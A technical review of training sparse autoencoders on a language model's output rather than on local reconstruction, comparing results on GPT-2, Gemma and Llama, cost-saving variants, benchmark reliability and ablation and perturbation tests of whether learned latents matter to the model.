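Braun and colleagues left out the error at the SAE's own layer so that the SAE could drop components with no function. This only partly works, because if no later layer reads or erases a component, omitting it adds the same squared error at every later layer. They acknowledge that penalizing error at later layers may encourage latents with less functional importance.

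### Results on GPT-2 small

The main experiments used the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, counting its twelve layers from zero. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents, 60 times the dimension of the stream, and was trained on about 410 million tokens of web text. Braun and colleagues repeated the training with a range of sparsity penalties, then chose three SAEs that increased GPT-2's loss by similar amounts. Without an SAE, GPT-2's loss on the test text was 3.139.

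| Training loss | Loss increase | L0 | Latents in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.145 | 69.4 | 26,000 |
| Output-only | 0.144 | 27.5 | 22,000 |
| Output and downstream | 0.125 | 36.8 | 15,000 |

The local SAE needed about two and a half times as many active latents as the output-only SAE for the same loss increase. At equal L0, both end-to-end SAEs had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss increase. The 45% figure comes from interpolating between the trained SAEs at L0 values from 50 to 300.

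The gap was smaller near the end of the model. These are the runs that Braun and colleagues matched by L0 at three layers:

| Layer | Local: L0 | Local: loss increase | Output-only: L0 | Output-only: loss increase | With downstream term: L0 | With downstream term: loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 0.101 | 18.6 | 0.043 | 17.9 | 0.039 |
| 6 | 42.8 | 0.228 | 39.7 | 0.099 | 36.8 | 0.124 |
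| 10 | 74.9 | 0.202 | 62.3 | 0.131 | 70.2 | 0.144 |

This pattern fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the prediction is sensitive to many more directions late in GPT-2 small than early on. When the prediction depends on many directions, squared error is a less bad substitute for the effect on the output.

The comparison seems fair to the local SAE. Braun and colleagues chose the architecture and most training settings to suit it, then reused them for the other two. Training it with a dictionary of 76,800 latents or on twice as much text did not noticeably help.

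The end-to-end SAEs' smaller loss increase is less surprising, since their training minimises something very close to it. Braun and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. The result shows that local SAEs devote many of their limited number of active latents to information that matters little to the output, but it can't show that the end-to-end latents are the units the model uses, because a dictionary could also lower the loss by steering the later layers in an unusual way.

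The number of latents in use is weaker evidence than L0. Raising the learning rate reduced this number for all three kinds of SAE, with little effect on the trade-off between L0 and loss. At layer 6, the end-to-end SAEs also had larger gradients, with an average size of 0.59 for the output-only SAE and 3.27 for the one with the downstream term, compared with 0.12 for the local SAE. Some of the fall from 26,000 latents to 15,000 may therefore come from the optimiser. The optimiser probably doesn't explain all of it, because at layer 10 the SAE with the downstream term had the smallest gradients of the three and still used fewer latents than the local SAE (25,000 compared with 33,000).

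Local SAEs also had more latents pointing in nearly the same direction. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary was 0.04 higher than in SAEs trained with the downstream term, and 0.166 higher than in the output-only SAE. Close neighbours suggest feature splitting, where several narrow latents replace one broad one. The finer distinctions reduce squared error, but the model's prediction may not depend on them.

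To check whether the latents were still interpretable, Braun and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label about 200 latents per SAE and GPT-3.5 Turbo predict the latents' strengths from the labels. They compared the local SAE with the end-to-end SAE that has the downstream term. At similar L0, the average scores differed by 0.03 or less at each layer, well within the margin of error. At similar loss increase, the end-to-end latents scored higher by 0.08 at layer 2 and 0.10 at layer 6, with no clear difference at layer 10. The higher scores could be due to sparsity alone, since matching on loss gives the local SAE about twice as many active latents. These results therefore don't clearly show that the downstream term made latents harder or easier to label.

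Training on the model's output took 2 to 3.5 times longer than training a local SAE. At layer 6, a local SAE took 4 hours 45 minutes on one A100 GPU, and an output-only SAE took 11 hours 20 minutes. Adding the downstream term took only 4 more minutes, because computing the output already requires computing the later activations.

### Drift in later layers

Training an SAE only to match the model's output did not make the activations in later layers match. Among the three layer 6 SAEs with similar loss increases, the output-only SAE had much larger squared errors than the local SAE at every later layer.

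The earlier example with the output $x_1 + x_2$ shows how an SAE can end up writing unusual activations. The writing vectors (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) both preserve this output exactly, but the first gives the better reconstruction. Dictionary directions have length one, so a latent's strength is the length of the vector it writes. The penalty on strengths is therefore smallest for the shortest vector that preserves the output, which is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71 against 0.82. As a result, the output-only loss is lower for the worse reconstruction.

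The downstream term works well against drift. With it, errors at later layers nearly matched the local SAE's, at about half the L0. Braun and colleagues found the same for SAEs at layers 2 and 10. At layer 6, reconstruction remained worse than the local SAE's, as expected when the loss omits that layer.

It is harder to say how much of the drift reflects a different computation. If the output-only SAE drops a large component that the rest of the model ignores, the squared error stays large at every later layer, even though those layers compute exactly what they did before. Braun and colleagues conclude only that the later layers may be doing something different. Weighting the error at each later layer by that layer's own $G$ would help to separate harmless omissions from changes in the computation.

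### Shrinking activations

Part of the drift comes from a change of scale. The penalty on total strength always pulls the strengths towards zero. In a local SAE, the squared error pulls back, and the reconstructions come out only slightly too short. The output-only loss pulls back much less. Braun and colleagues measured the average length of the reconstruction as a fraction of the original length, leaving out the first position of each text:

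| Layer | Local | Output-only | With downstream term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

Layer normalisation removes most of the effect of shortening an activation, so the next attention or MLP block receives nearly the same input at 31% of the activation's original length as at full length.

The shrinkage gives later layers' additions too much weight, because those layers still write vectors of normal size into a much shorter stream. If the stream normally has length 10 and a later layer adds a vector of length 1, shrinking the stream to 3.1 makes the addition more than three times as large relative to the stream as it should be. The KL divergence penalises this only to the extent that it changes the prediction. At layer 10, only two layers are left to add anything, which may be why the reconstructions there shrink most.

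The downstream term repairs only part of the shrinkage. It raises the ratio from 0.31 to 0.56 at layer 6, and from 0.15 to 0.32 at layer 10. The term's weight was much lower at layer 10 (0.05, compared with 2.5 at the other two layers), and Braun and colleagues say that they did little tuning of this loss. The term can be effective where shrinkage would cause a large squared error, as it would at the first position. Activations there are very long, around 3,000 at layer 6. The output-only SAE shrank them to 11% of their length, while the SAE with the downstream term kept 99%.

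Shrinkage accounts for only part of the drift. When Braun and colleagues normalised the activations before comparing them, the end-to-end SAEs explained much more of the variance in later layers, but the differences between the three SAEs followed roughly the same pattern. Both end-to-end SAEs reproduced the direction of the original activation less accurately than the local SAE did.

Shrinkage does not affect the comparison of L0, which counts active latents regardless of their strength. But it makes latent strengths in an output-only SAE not comparable to those in a local SAE. TopK SAEs do not penalize strengths, so they avoid this cause of shrinkage, although the output loss still does little to keep the length accurate.

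### Different latents from different seeds

Braun and colleagues also trained each kind of SAE twice, with different random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of text. They compared each latent's direction with the most similar one in the other run's dictionary. The two local SAEs had similar directions, and so did the two SAEs trained with the downstream term. The two output-only SAEs had quite different directions but nearly the same L0 and loss increase.

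This is probably the most serious problem with the output-only loss. If two very different dictionaries preserve the output equally well, preserving the output isn't enough to identify the model's units, and a researcher has no reason to prefer one run's latents to another's. The downstream term removes most of the disagreement between runs, presumably because it rules out many of the other ways of producing the same prediction.

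Later work suggests that the local SAE is a less reliable standard of comparison than it seemed in 2024. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of latents match between large local SAEs trained from different seeds, under one-to-one matching with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Agreement is higher for smaller models and smaller dictionaries. The same 2025 paper reports that an average of 93.3% of latents matched across five retrainings of an SAE with just 15 latents.

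*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained 21 local TopK SAEs at each layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each, and found that the share of latents that recur across runs rises towards the later layers. The recurring latents were also much more likely to have a close match in the next layer's dictionary.

These papers measure agreement differently from Braun and colleagues, who let several latents share the same best match, so the figures can't be compared directly. The output-only SAE is still clearly less stable than the local SAE on the same model and by the same measure. But the downstream term only restores stability to the level of a local SAE, which may not be very high at larger sizes. Stability also isn't enough to show that a unit matters, since PCA returns the same directions every time (up to sign), including those that later computation doesn't use.

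### Larger models

Braun and colleagues obtained their 2024 results on GPT-2 small and TinyStories-1M, which were small models even then. Several groups have since trained SAEs on the output of models with one to eight billion parameters, and the advantage in loss has mostly carried over.

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) trained output-only SAEs as a baseline for their own method, which takes less compute. They used TopK SAEs with 64 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and recorded how long each SAE had to train before the model's loss, with the reconstruction inserted, fell to a given level.

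| Model | Loss to reach | Local SAE | Output-only SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 59 hours | 37 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.59 | not reached | 79 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | not reached | 243 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | not reached | 96 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | not reached | 156 hours |

On Gemma, the output-only SAE reached a loss of 2.60 sooner than the local SAE did. Each of its training steps takes longer but lowers the loss more. Its total training times are long because training continued to losses that the local SAE never reached with 2 billion tokens on Gemma or 4 billion on Llama.

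Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a case where the advantage disappears. He trained TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with a combination of the KL divergence and the squared error at the SAE's own layer, a term that neither end-to-end loss of Braun and colleagues includes. With 160 active latents, training on squared error alone did as well or slightly better. This would be expected if the output loss helps mainly by affecting which directions are represented, since that choice matters less when there is room for more of them.

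Karvonen also explains why the increase from end-to-end training can be far larger than a factor of 3.5. Researchers normally collect activations once and reuse them for many SAEs. For six SAEs at a middle layer, he estimates that end-to-end training could multiply the computation spent on running the model by up to 48. The second forward pass and the backward pass contribute a factor of 4, running the layers after the SAE contributes a factor of 2, and repeating everything for each SAE contributes a factor of 6. The increase was smaller for Braun and colleagues partly because GPT-2 small takes so little computation to run compared with an SAE with 46,080 latents. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs also scored lower than ordinary ones on several interpretability benchmarks, and he found that a short fine-tuning at the end of ordinary training usually lowered the loss about as much as end-to-end training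 did.

More data may help output-trained SAEs less than local ones. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained both kinds on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 144 million tokens. The label scores of the SAEs trained on KL divergence levelled off at around 72 million tokens. Raising the number of active latents from 16 to 50 helped the local SAEs a lot but the KL-trained ones only a little. On a test of whether any single latent tracked user attributes such as marital status, the KL-trained SAEs got worse with more data. The researchers suggest that the KL divergence may be too easy to minimise, leaving little training signal once the predictions are nearly right. A model can represent many facts about its user that hardly affect the next few tokens, and training an SAE on those tokens does little to make it represent those facts.

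There is also some evidence that larger local SAEs preserve the model's output better. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) raises the same worry as Braun and colleagues about reconstruction error, but finds that squared error and KL divergence fall together, following a power law, when the dictionary grows and L0 stays fixed. Squared error is therefore a good guide to the effect on the output among local SAEs of one design. This is consistent with the GPT-2 results, because an SAE trained on a different loss can still have a much lower KL divergence for the same squared error.

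Large public collections of SAEs are still trained mainly on reconstruction. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, but fine-tuned only a few end to end. Their fine-tuning loss, like Karvonen's, combines the KL divergence with the SAE's reconstruction error. Neither this loss nor the output-only loss of Chen and colleagues includes the downstream term, so whether that term reduces drift and seed dependence at this scale, as it did on GPT-2, remains to be tested.

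## Adding downstream information to a dictionary at lower cost

End-to-end training runs the model's later layers forwards and backwards at every step, and repeats this for every new SAE. Two methods that need less compute use downstream information more sparingly. The gradient-aware SAE of Olmo and colleagues uses it only to choose which latents are active. Karvonen trains an ordinary local SAE and adds the KL divergence to the loss only at the very end of training.

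### Selecting latents by gradient

A TopK SAE normally keeps the $k$ latents with the largest strengths, and the gradient-aware SAE changes only this choice. Let $z_i$ be the strength of latent $i$, $d_i$ its dictionary direction, and $g$ the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activation. The SAE keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores

$$z_i + \beta\, z_i\,|d_i\cdot g|.$$

The product $z_i\,|d_i\cdot g|$ is a first-order estimate of how much the loss would change if latent $i$'s contribution were removed. The reconstruction uses the selected latents at their original strengths $z_i$, and the dictionary's training loss is still plain squared error.

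Olmo and colleagues set $\beta$ to $10^5$, which offsets the very small gradients. In their SAEs, the average derivative of the loss along a latent's direction was around $2.5\times10^{-5}$, so the second term is typically about 2.5 times the first. A latent with that derivative and a strength of 4 scores 14, so it ranks above a latent with a strength of 10 and no effect on the loss, which scores 10. When they made $\beta$ too large, both the reconstruction and the model's loss got worse.

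The rule affects what the SAE learns because only the active latents receive updates. The decoder has to reconstruct the activation from directions that affect the loss, and the encoder learns to detect those directions. Olmo and colleagues preferred this to including gradients in the training loss, which they found unstable and compute-intensive.

The gradient $g$ depends on the model and the text but not on the SAE. In principle, one could therefore compute it once, store it beside each activation and reuse it for many SAEs, which would double the storage. End-to-end training doesn't allow this reuse, because the output depends on the SAE's current reconstruction. However, a gradient-aware SAE needs the gradient whenever anyone uses it, even after training. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge this requirement, though they saw no significant increase in computational overhead on GPT-2.

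A less obvious drawback is that the loss depends on the next token, so the choice of active latents at each position depends on a token the model has not yet received. This is awkward if the latents are supposed to describe the model's state. It could also inflate the SAE's results in tests of loss, since the rule favours latents that matter for the same token on which the test scores the model. Using a label sampled from the model's own prediction would avoid the problem.

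The choice of label may not make much difference in practice. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related gradient score to choose which layer's activation to reconstruct at each token. The change in loss was −0.197 with the true next token as the label and −0.206 with the model's own top prediction. But this result may not carry over to choosing 32 latents out of thousands, which is a much finer decision than choosing a layer.

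### Results of the gradient-aware SAE

Olmo and colleagues ran most of their tests at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, training on about 14 million tokens. One of the clearer differences was the share of dead latents, which they defined as those inactive for five batches in a row.

| Active latents | TopK | Gradient-aware | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 81% | 71% | 68% |
| 32 | 43% | 34% | 29% |
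| 64 | 26% | 19% | 16% |

A plausible reason for the lower share of dead latents is that the gradient varies from input to input, which gives weak latents an occasional chance to be active and receive an update. End-to-end SAEs had even fewer dead latents. Other methods reduce the number of dead latents without using downstream information. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, researchers at OpenAI initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that gives dead latents something to reconstruct. Only 7% of the 16 million latents in their largest SAE were dead, by a stricter definition. So the lower share of dead latents is useful, but it isn't strong evidence that the gradient finds better units.

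The gradient-aware SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the TopK SAE and raised the model's loss slightly less, mainly when more latents were active. The same was true on average in larger versions of GPT-2. Three people who didn't know which SAE they were looking at judged the gradient-aware and TopK latents about equally interpretable, and the end-to-end latents slightly less so.

The two SAEs differed much more in steering. Olmo and colleagues projected each latent's direction through the unembedding matrix and took the highest-scoring tokens as that latent's associated tokens. They added a vector along that direction to GPT-2's activations and measured how much the probability of those tokens rose. The average rise was more than five times as large for gradient-aware latents as for TopK latents, and the probability of all other tokens rose less. The most effective latents of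 the two SAEs were about equally effective, but the averages differed because the gradient-aware SAE had fewer latents with no effect on their associated tokens.

The definition of "associated" matters because the projection skips all the layers between the latent and the output. Suppose a latent records that a bracket is open, and a later layer uses this to predict a closing bracket. The latent's direction might not point towards closing brackets, so the test could count it as having no effect, or an effect on the wrong tokens. A direction that already points at particular tokens does well almost automatically, and selecting latents by the gradient of the next-token loss may well favour such directions.

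The derivatives that Olmo and colleagues report fit this explanation. For latents with typical similarity to their neighbours, the average derivative of the loss was $2.54\times10^{-5}$ in the gradient-aware SAE and $2.31\times10^{-5}$ in the TopK SAE, a difference of about 10%. Much of the fivefold difference in steering may therefore come from better alignment with the vocabulary rather than a larger effect on the loss. However, these averages come from samples of 30 latents, and a derivative may not predict the effect of a long steering vector.

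Chen and colleagues decided against this steering test because it doesn't follow the practice they consider best, which is to check that steering makes texts about the intended subject more likely without affecting unrelated texts. A bracket latent would get credit on the preferred check if steering with it made suitable text more likely, whatever its direction looked like in the vocabulary.

The gradient-aware SAE also had more latents pointing in nearly the same direction as another latent. The derivative was larger for these crowded latents than for isolated ones ($2.86\times10^{-5}$ versus $2.07\times10^{-5}$), so the extra latents seem to be concentrated where the loss is sensitive. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the extra latents represent useful distinctions or are copies of one unit.

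They also point out that the rule could give misleading results on activation plateaus, where the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes. They suggest that higher derivatives might help, but don't know how to use them efficiently.

### A short fine-tuning on the output

Karvonen's method avoids this problem, since it runs the model on the actual reconstruction. It also spares most of the cost, because nearly all the training uses stored activations and squared error. For the last 25 million tokens, the loss becomes

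$$L = \tfrac12\big(E + \alpha K\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{E}{K},$$

where $E$ is the squared reconstruction error and $K$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. The training code recomputes $\alpha$ for each batch and has to treat it as a constant when differentiating, or else $K$ would cancel out of the loss. The gradient is then

$$\nabla L = \frac{E}{2}\left(\frac{\nabla E}{E} + \frac{\nabla K}{K}\right),$$

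so a one per cent reduction in either quantity is worth the same.

This rule sets the weight automatically, whereas Braun and colleagues chose the weight on their downstream term by hand. This helps because the ratio between the two losses ranged from about 50 to 1,000 across models and layers in Karvonen's experiments. The rule also keeps the total loss at the size of the original squared error, so an SAE with a sparsity penalty can keep nearly the same penalty. L0 still drifted a little, and Karvonen used a small automatic adjustment to hold it steady.

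The fine-tuning removed 20% to 50% of the loss increase. To compare it with full end-to-end training, Karvonen trained SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B for 500 million tokens, using the combined loss either throughout or only for the last 5% of training. With 40, 80 or 160 active latents, the short fine-tuning matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time. He estimates that the saving can easily exceed 90% when researchers train many SAEs on the same stored activations.

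The exception was the SAE with only 20 active latents, where the short fine-tuning did worse and was still improving when it stopped. Karvonen suggests that more data or a different learning rate might help. Or perhaps the choice of what to represent matters more with so few active latents, and 25 million tokens are too few to change it. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

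The squared error stays in the loss because it keeps the reconstructions close to the real activations while barely reducing output quality. When Karvonen fine-tuned on the KL divergence alone, the model's loss was virtually the same but the reconstructions were significantly worse.

### How simple the correction can be

If 5% of the training is enough to match end-to-end training, the local SAE must already have learned most of what was needed to match it. To test how small a change would be enough, Karvonen froze the SAE's weights and trained only a low-rank addition to each weight matrix, formed by multiplying two thin matrices. A rank-2 addition gave more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning all the weights.

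A rank-2 change is too restricted to add thousands of missing units. In the decoder, the correction to every reconstruction lies in one fixed plane of the activation space, which has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. In the encoder, the correction to every latent's strength depends on just two numbers read from the activation.

Karvonen also tried leaving the SAE unchanged and passing its reconstruction through either a low-rank linear map or a small MLP. Each gave about 60% of the improvement. But adding either one to an SAE he had already fine-tuned hardly reduced the loss further. If the corrections repaired different faults, their benefits should have at least partly added up. He concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct.

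Chen and colleagues got similar results by freezing the SAE and training low-rank additions to the weights of the language model around it, so that the model would give its original predictions despite the SAE's errors. On Google's public Gemma Scope SAEs, this removed 30% to 55% of the loss increase after only 15 million tokens. Changing just the first layer after the SAE gave 88% of the benefit of changing all the later layers. However, the loss got worse on 37% of tokens. In Karvonen's comparison, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers and, again, combining the two added little.

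The disadvantage of adapting the model is that researchers then study a slightly different one. Adaptation may still be worthwhile when they need many SAEs at once, because the SAEs' errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, the loss was 7.83, which makes the model useless for most purposes. Adaptation reduced the loss to 2.78.

It is tempting to explain the simple fault by saying that squared error gives too little weight to influential directions, and that the correction restores the balance. But a linear correction after the SAE can't do this. Write the reconstruction as $\hat a = D^\top z + b_d$. When squared error alone has fully trained the decoder, the error has no remaining linear relation to the strengths:

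$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\hat a)\,z^\top\big] = 0.$$

If we hold the latents' strengths $z$ fixed and replace squared error with $(a-\hat a)^\top M (a-\hat a)$, where $M$ is any fixed sensitivity matrix, the condition for the best decoder becomes $M\,\mathbb{E}[(a-\hat a)\,z^\top] = 0$. The decoder that minimizes squared error already satisfies this condition, so it is also best for every other fixed weighting of directions.

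The improvement must therefore come from something that a fixed $M$ leaves out. The model's sensitivity varies between inputs and may be correlated with the SAE's errors. The errors may also be too large for a formula that assumes small changes. For example, a least-squares reconstruction varies less than the original activation, especially along directions that the SAE captures poorly, and later layers might respond badly to values that are systematically too small. Stretching a few directions would fix that. Incomplete training of the SAE could also contribute, and nobody seems to have identified the cause.

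Zeng and colleagues froze their SAE's encoder and fine-tuned only the decoder on reconstruction error and KL divergence. The same latents were therefore active on the same inputs with the same strengths, and only their decoder directions changed. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 in their units, close to the 109 of an ordinary TopK SAE on the same model.

This SAE was unusual because, before fine-tuning, the model's loss was 0.20 lower with the SAE's reconstructions than with the original activations. After fine-tuning, it was 0.07 higher. Zeng and colleagues regard the lower loss as a strength of their method, but the fine-tuned version seems preferable for someone who wants to know what the model computes, because it gives predictions much closer to the model's own.

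These results weaken the case that a lower loss increase shows better units, because a small repair to a dictionary chosen by activation statistics can apparently provide much of what end-to-end training gains over local training. But even full fine-tuning left at least half of the loss increase, and a rank-2 correction left more. Much of the remainder could still come from missing units, including some that full end-to-end training with the same number of active latents doesn't find either.

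### Reconstruction error and KL divergence

A fault that is common to all local SAEs would also be compatible with the power law that relates KL divergence to squared error in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* when the dictionary grows at a fixed L0. For small errors, we would expect something like this. If $C$ is the average of $(a-\hat a)(a-\hat a)^\top$, and we average the sensitivity matrix separately, then

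$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(MC).$$

The squared error is $\mathrm{tr}(C)$. If a larger dictionary makes the errors smaller without changing their directions, both quantities fall by the same factor. A regular relation between them therefore suggests that larger dictionaries improve influential and uninfluential directions at steady relative rates. It doesn't show that the two kinds of direction get equal priority, or that the SAE uses a limited number of latents well.

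The relation between squared error and loss increase also depends on the SAE's design. At the same squared error, TopK SAEs increased the model's loss less than other kinds did. When the OpenAI researchers ran a trained TopK SAE with many more active latents than in training, the squared error became substantially worse, while the model's loss worsened less.

Even a very good reconstruction can change the model's output substantially. With the 16-million-latent SAE inserted, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. A more common measure compares the loss with the loss when the activation is set to zero. By that measure, the same SAE recovered 98.2% of the model's performance, but zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that almost any reconstruction would score well.

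Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a sharper separation between the two kinds of error. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero. This alone gave worse reconstruction and higher KL divergence than transcoders. They then multiplied each layer's result by a single matrix, trained with a loss that combined reconstruction error with the KL divergence, scaled by Karvonen's method. This brought the KL divergence below the transcoders', but the reconstruction error stayed substantially higher. Adding a linear shortcut from the layer's input improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence.

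Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be right, but the comparison favours the neurons, because only they received training on the model's output. Judging by Karvonen's results, brief fine-tuning would probably have lowered the transcoders' KL divergence too. The experiment does show that a linear correction can greatly improve the output without learning new units, since the neurons were already in the model.

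*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with SAEs that keep some weights fixed at random values. Both had similar cross-entropy loss and KL divergence, so these measures don't distinguish learned latents from partly random ones.

### Scores on SAEBench

Karvonen also tested his SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests that he and others built to measure how useful an SAE's latents are. These are the tests that matter most here:

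- Sparse probing measures how well one or a few latents identify a known concept, such as a profession.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears after removing the latents linked to gender.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important for recognising one class, and checks that the recognition of other classes survives.
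- RAVEL measures whether changing some latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as a city's location, without altering others, such as the language spoken there.

Fine-tuning substantially improved SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty on sparse probing and RAVEL, but made them worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, scoring higher on the correlation and perturbation tests and lower on RAVEL. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs had more room to improve because their reconstructions were worse to begin with and the sparsity penalty had shrunk their latents' strengths.

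Fully end-to-end SAEs did notably worse than local ones on RAVEL, both removal tests, and a test for feature absorption, in which a broad latent stays inactive on inputs that a narrower latent covers. Their loss was about the same as the fine-tuned SAEs' loss. Two dictionaries can therefore preserve the output equally well and still differ in which concepts their latents separate. Karvonen wonders whether the cause is correlation between consecutive tokens in a batch, since training on the output prevents shuffling. This seems unlikely to explain much of the difference, because the local SAEs in this comparison were trained on the same unshuffled text. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 during fine-tuning also had little effect.

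Some of the tests are doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that when both removal tests removed 500 latents, they gave SAEs lower scores the longer the SAEs had trained. On artificial data with known features, scores from targeted probe perturbation with ten latents had a correlation of −0.03 with how well an SAE had learned those features. Spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either test.

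The scores are also noisy. Chen and colleagues report that adapting the model raised the sparse-probing score for a single latent by 0.028, from 0.732 to 0.760. Chanin estimates, for the same model and layer but a different SAE, that the scores of two single runs on this test must differ by 0.035 before the difference can be distinguished from noise.

The lower RAVEL scores of end-to-end SAEs are harder to dismiss. Chanin found that RAVEL's main score hardly changes when the test is repeated and is one of the few that distinguish similar SAEs, although he couldn't check it against known features. Karvonen cautions that such tests give higher scores to latents that separate human concepts neatly, while the model's internal representations may be more entangled. An end-to-end SAE could therefore be more faithful to the model and still score lower. But it would also score lower if it reached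 the same output by a route the model doesn't normally use, and its loss would look just as good.

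## Testing whether the chosen directions matter to the model

A basis or dictionary chosen to preserve the model's output will usually preserve it on similar text, so a small increase in loss mostly shows that the optimisation worked. Braun and colleagues raise this objection themselves, as a possible case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. They answer that explaining the network's performance is itself the goal.

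This is a good reason to choose the training loss, but a weaker reason to trust the individual units. The 768 coordinates of GPT-2's residual stream together account for all of the model's performance, and so does any rotation of them, so we can't use performance to choose between complete bases. Sparsity narrows the choice, but not enough, since output-only SAEs trained from two seeds had nearly the same L0 and loss increase but quite different latents. The downstream term is also hard to justify by performance alone, because adding it left the trade-off between L0 and loss about the same. Braun and colleagues added it because they also wanted the later layers to reach the prediction in their usual way, which is a separate goal that needs its own evidence.

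### Tests outside the training loss

| Test | Procedure | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb | Add a vector along the unit to the original activation | The output changes no more than it does for a comparable random vector |
| Ablate | Remove the unit's contribution | The output stays the same, or the damage comes from upsetting other units |
| Retrain | Repeat the training with a new seed | No similar unit appears |
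| Compare later activations | Insert the reconstruction and run the later layers | The prediction is right, but the later activations are unlike the original ones |
| Change the inputs or the task | Use other kinds of text, or a task that the training loss did not include | The loss increase jumps, or the unit is no help with the task |

Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing another. The synthetic activations that Giglemiani and colleagues built from SAE latents did well in a sensitivity test but lacked the activation plateaus that real activations have.

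Testing on new inputs is the easiest check to add. Braun and colleagues cite a case in which SAEs trained on texts of one length failed on activations from longer texts. For new tasks, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists tests like those in SAEBench, as well as unlearning (removing particular knowledge from a model). A failure on such a task is harder to interpret than a jump in loss, because a unit the model uses may not match the human concept in the task.

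### Ablating latents that cancel each other

The damage from an ablation can come from the units that remain, even though ablation looks like the most direct test. Suppose an activation is (8, 0), and an SAE writes it as the sum of two latents, each with strength 5, along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Removing the second latent leaves (4, 3), which halves the first coordinate and raises the second from 0 to 3. If later layers are sensitive to the second coordinate, the removed latent will look important because it had been cancelling the other latent's contribution there.

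Delisle and Tan found this in real models. Of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects in GPT-2, an average of 47 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from another seed. For 50 latents chosen at random, the number would be between 19 and 27 in the five most affected models. In these models, one principal component holds most of the variance, and each TopK SAE reconstructs it from a different set of partly aligned latents. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent perpendicular to this component did, on average, 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent.

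A penalty on the latents' strengths largely fixes the problem. In the example, it would favor a single latent along (1, 0), with a strength of 8, over the two latents, whose strengths total 10. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction error. Braun and colleagues' SAEs already have this penalty, so ablation rankings should be more reliable for them than for the TopK SAEs used in most later work on end-to-end training.

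Averaging a latent's ablation effects can also hide what it does. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares how the logits change when the same latent is removed in different contexts. For most latents, no single fixed vector describes these changes, and some latents shift the output in opposite directions depending on the context. A test should therefore record how the effects vary as well as their mean.

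### Perturbing GPT-2 along SAE latents

Adding a vector to the original activation avoids the problem of cancellation, but the result means little without a baseline. In 2024, Lee and Heimersheim worked out a fairer baseline and used it to compare local and end-to-end latents. They studied the residual stream before layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where Braun and colleagues had trained their main SAEs. On about 2 million tokens of web text, in 16,000 sequences of 128, they replaced each activation $x$ by

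$$x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 101. For scale, two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart on average. They measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions and averaged it over all tokens.

A uniformly random direction is too weak a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, while a uniformly random vector spreads its length evenly over all 768 dimensions, so much of it lies in directions where activations barely vary. A latent could have a larger effect than a random direction just because it points where activations usually vary.

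Heimersheim and Mendel had tried to correct for this by drawing a random activation $r$ with the mean and covariance of real ones, then moving from $x$ towards it. However, the direction $r - x$ contains $-x$. Moving along it also removes part of the original activation, which is closer to ablation than to adding something new. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two such random activations:

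$$d \propto r_1 - r_2.$$

The means cancel, and the covariance of the difference is $2\Sigma$, so the direction follows the usual spread of activations without containing $x$.

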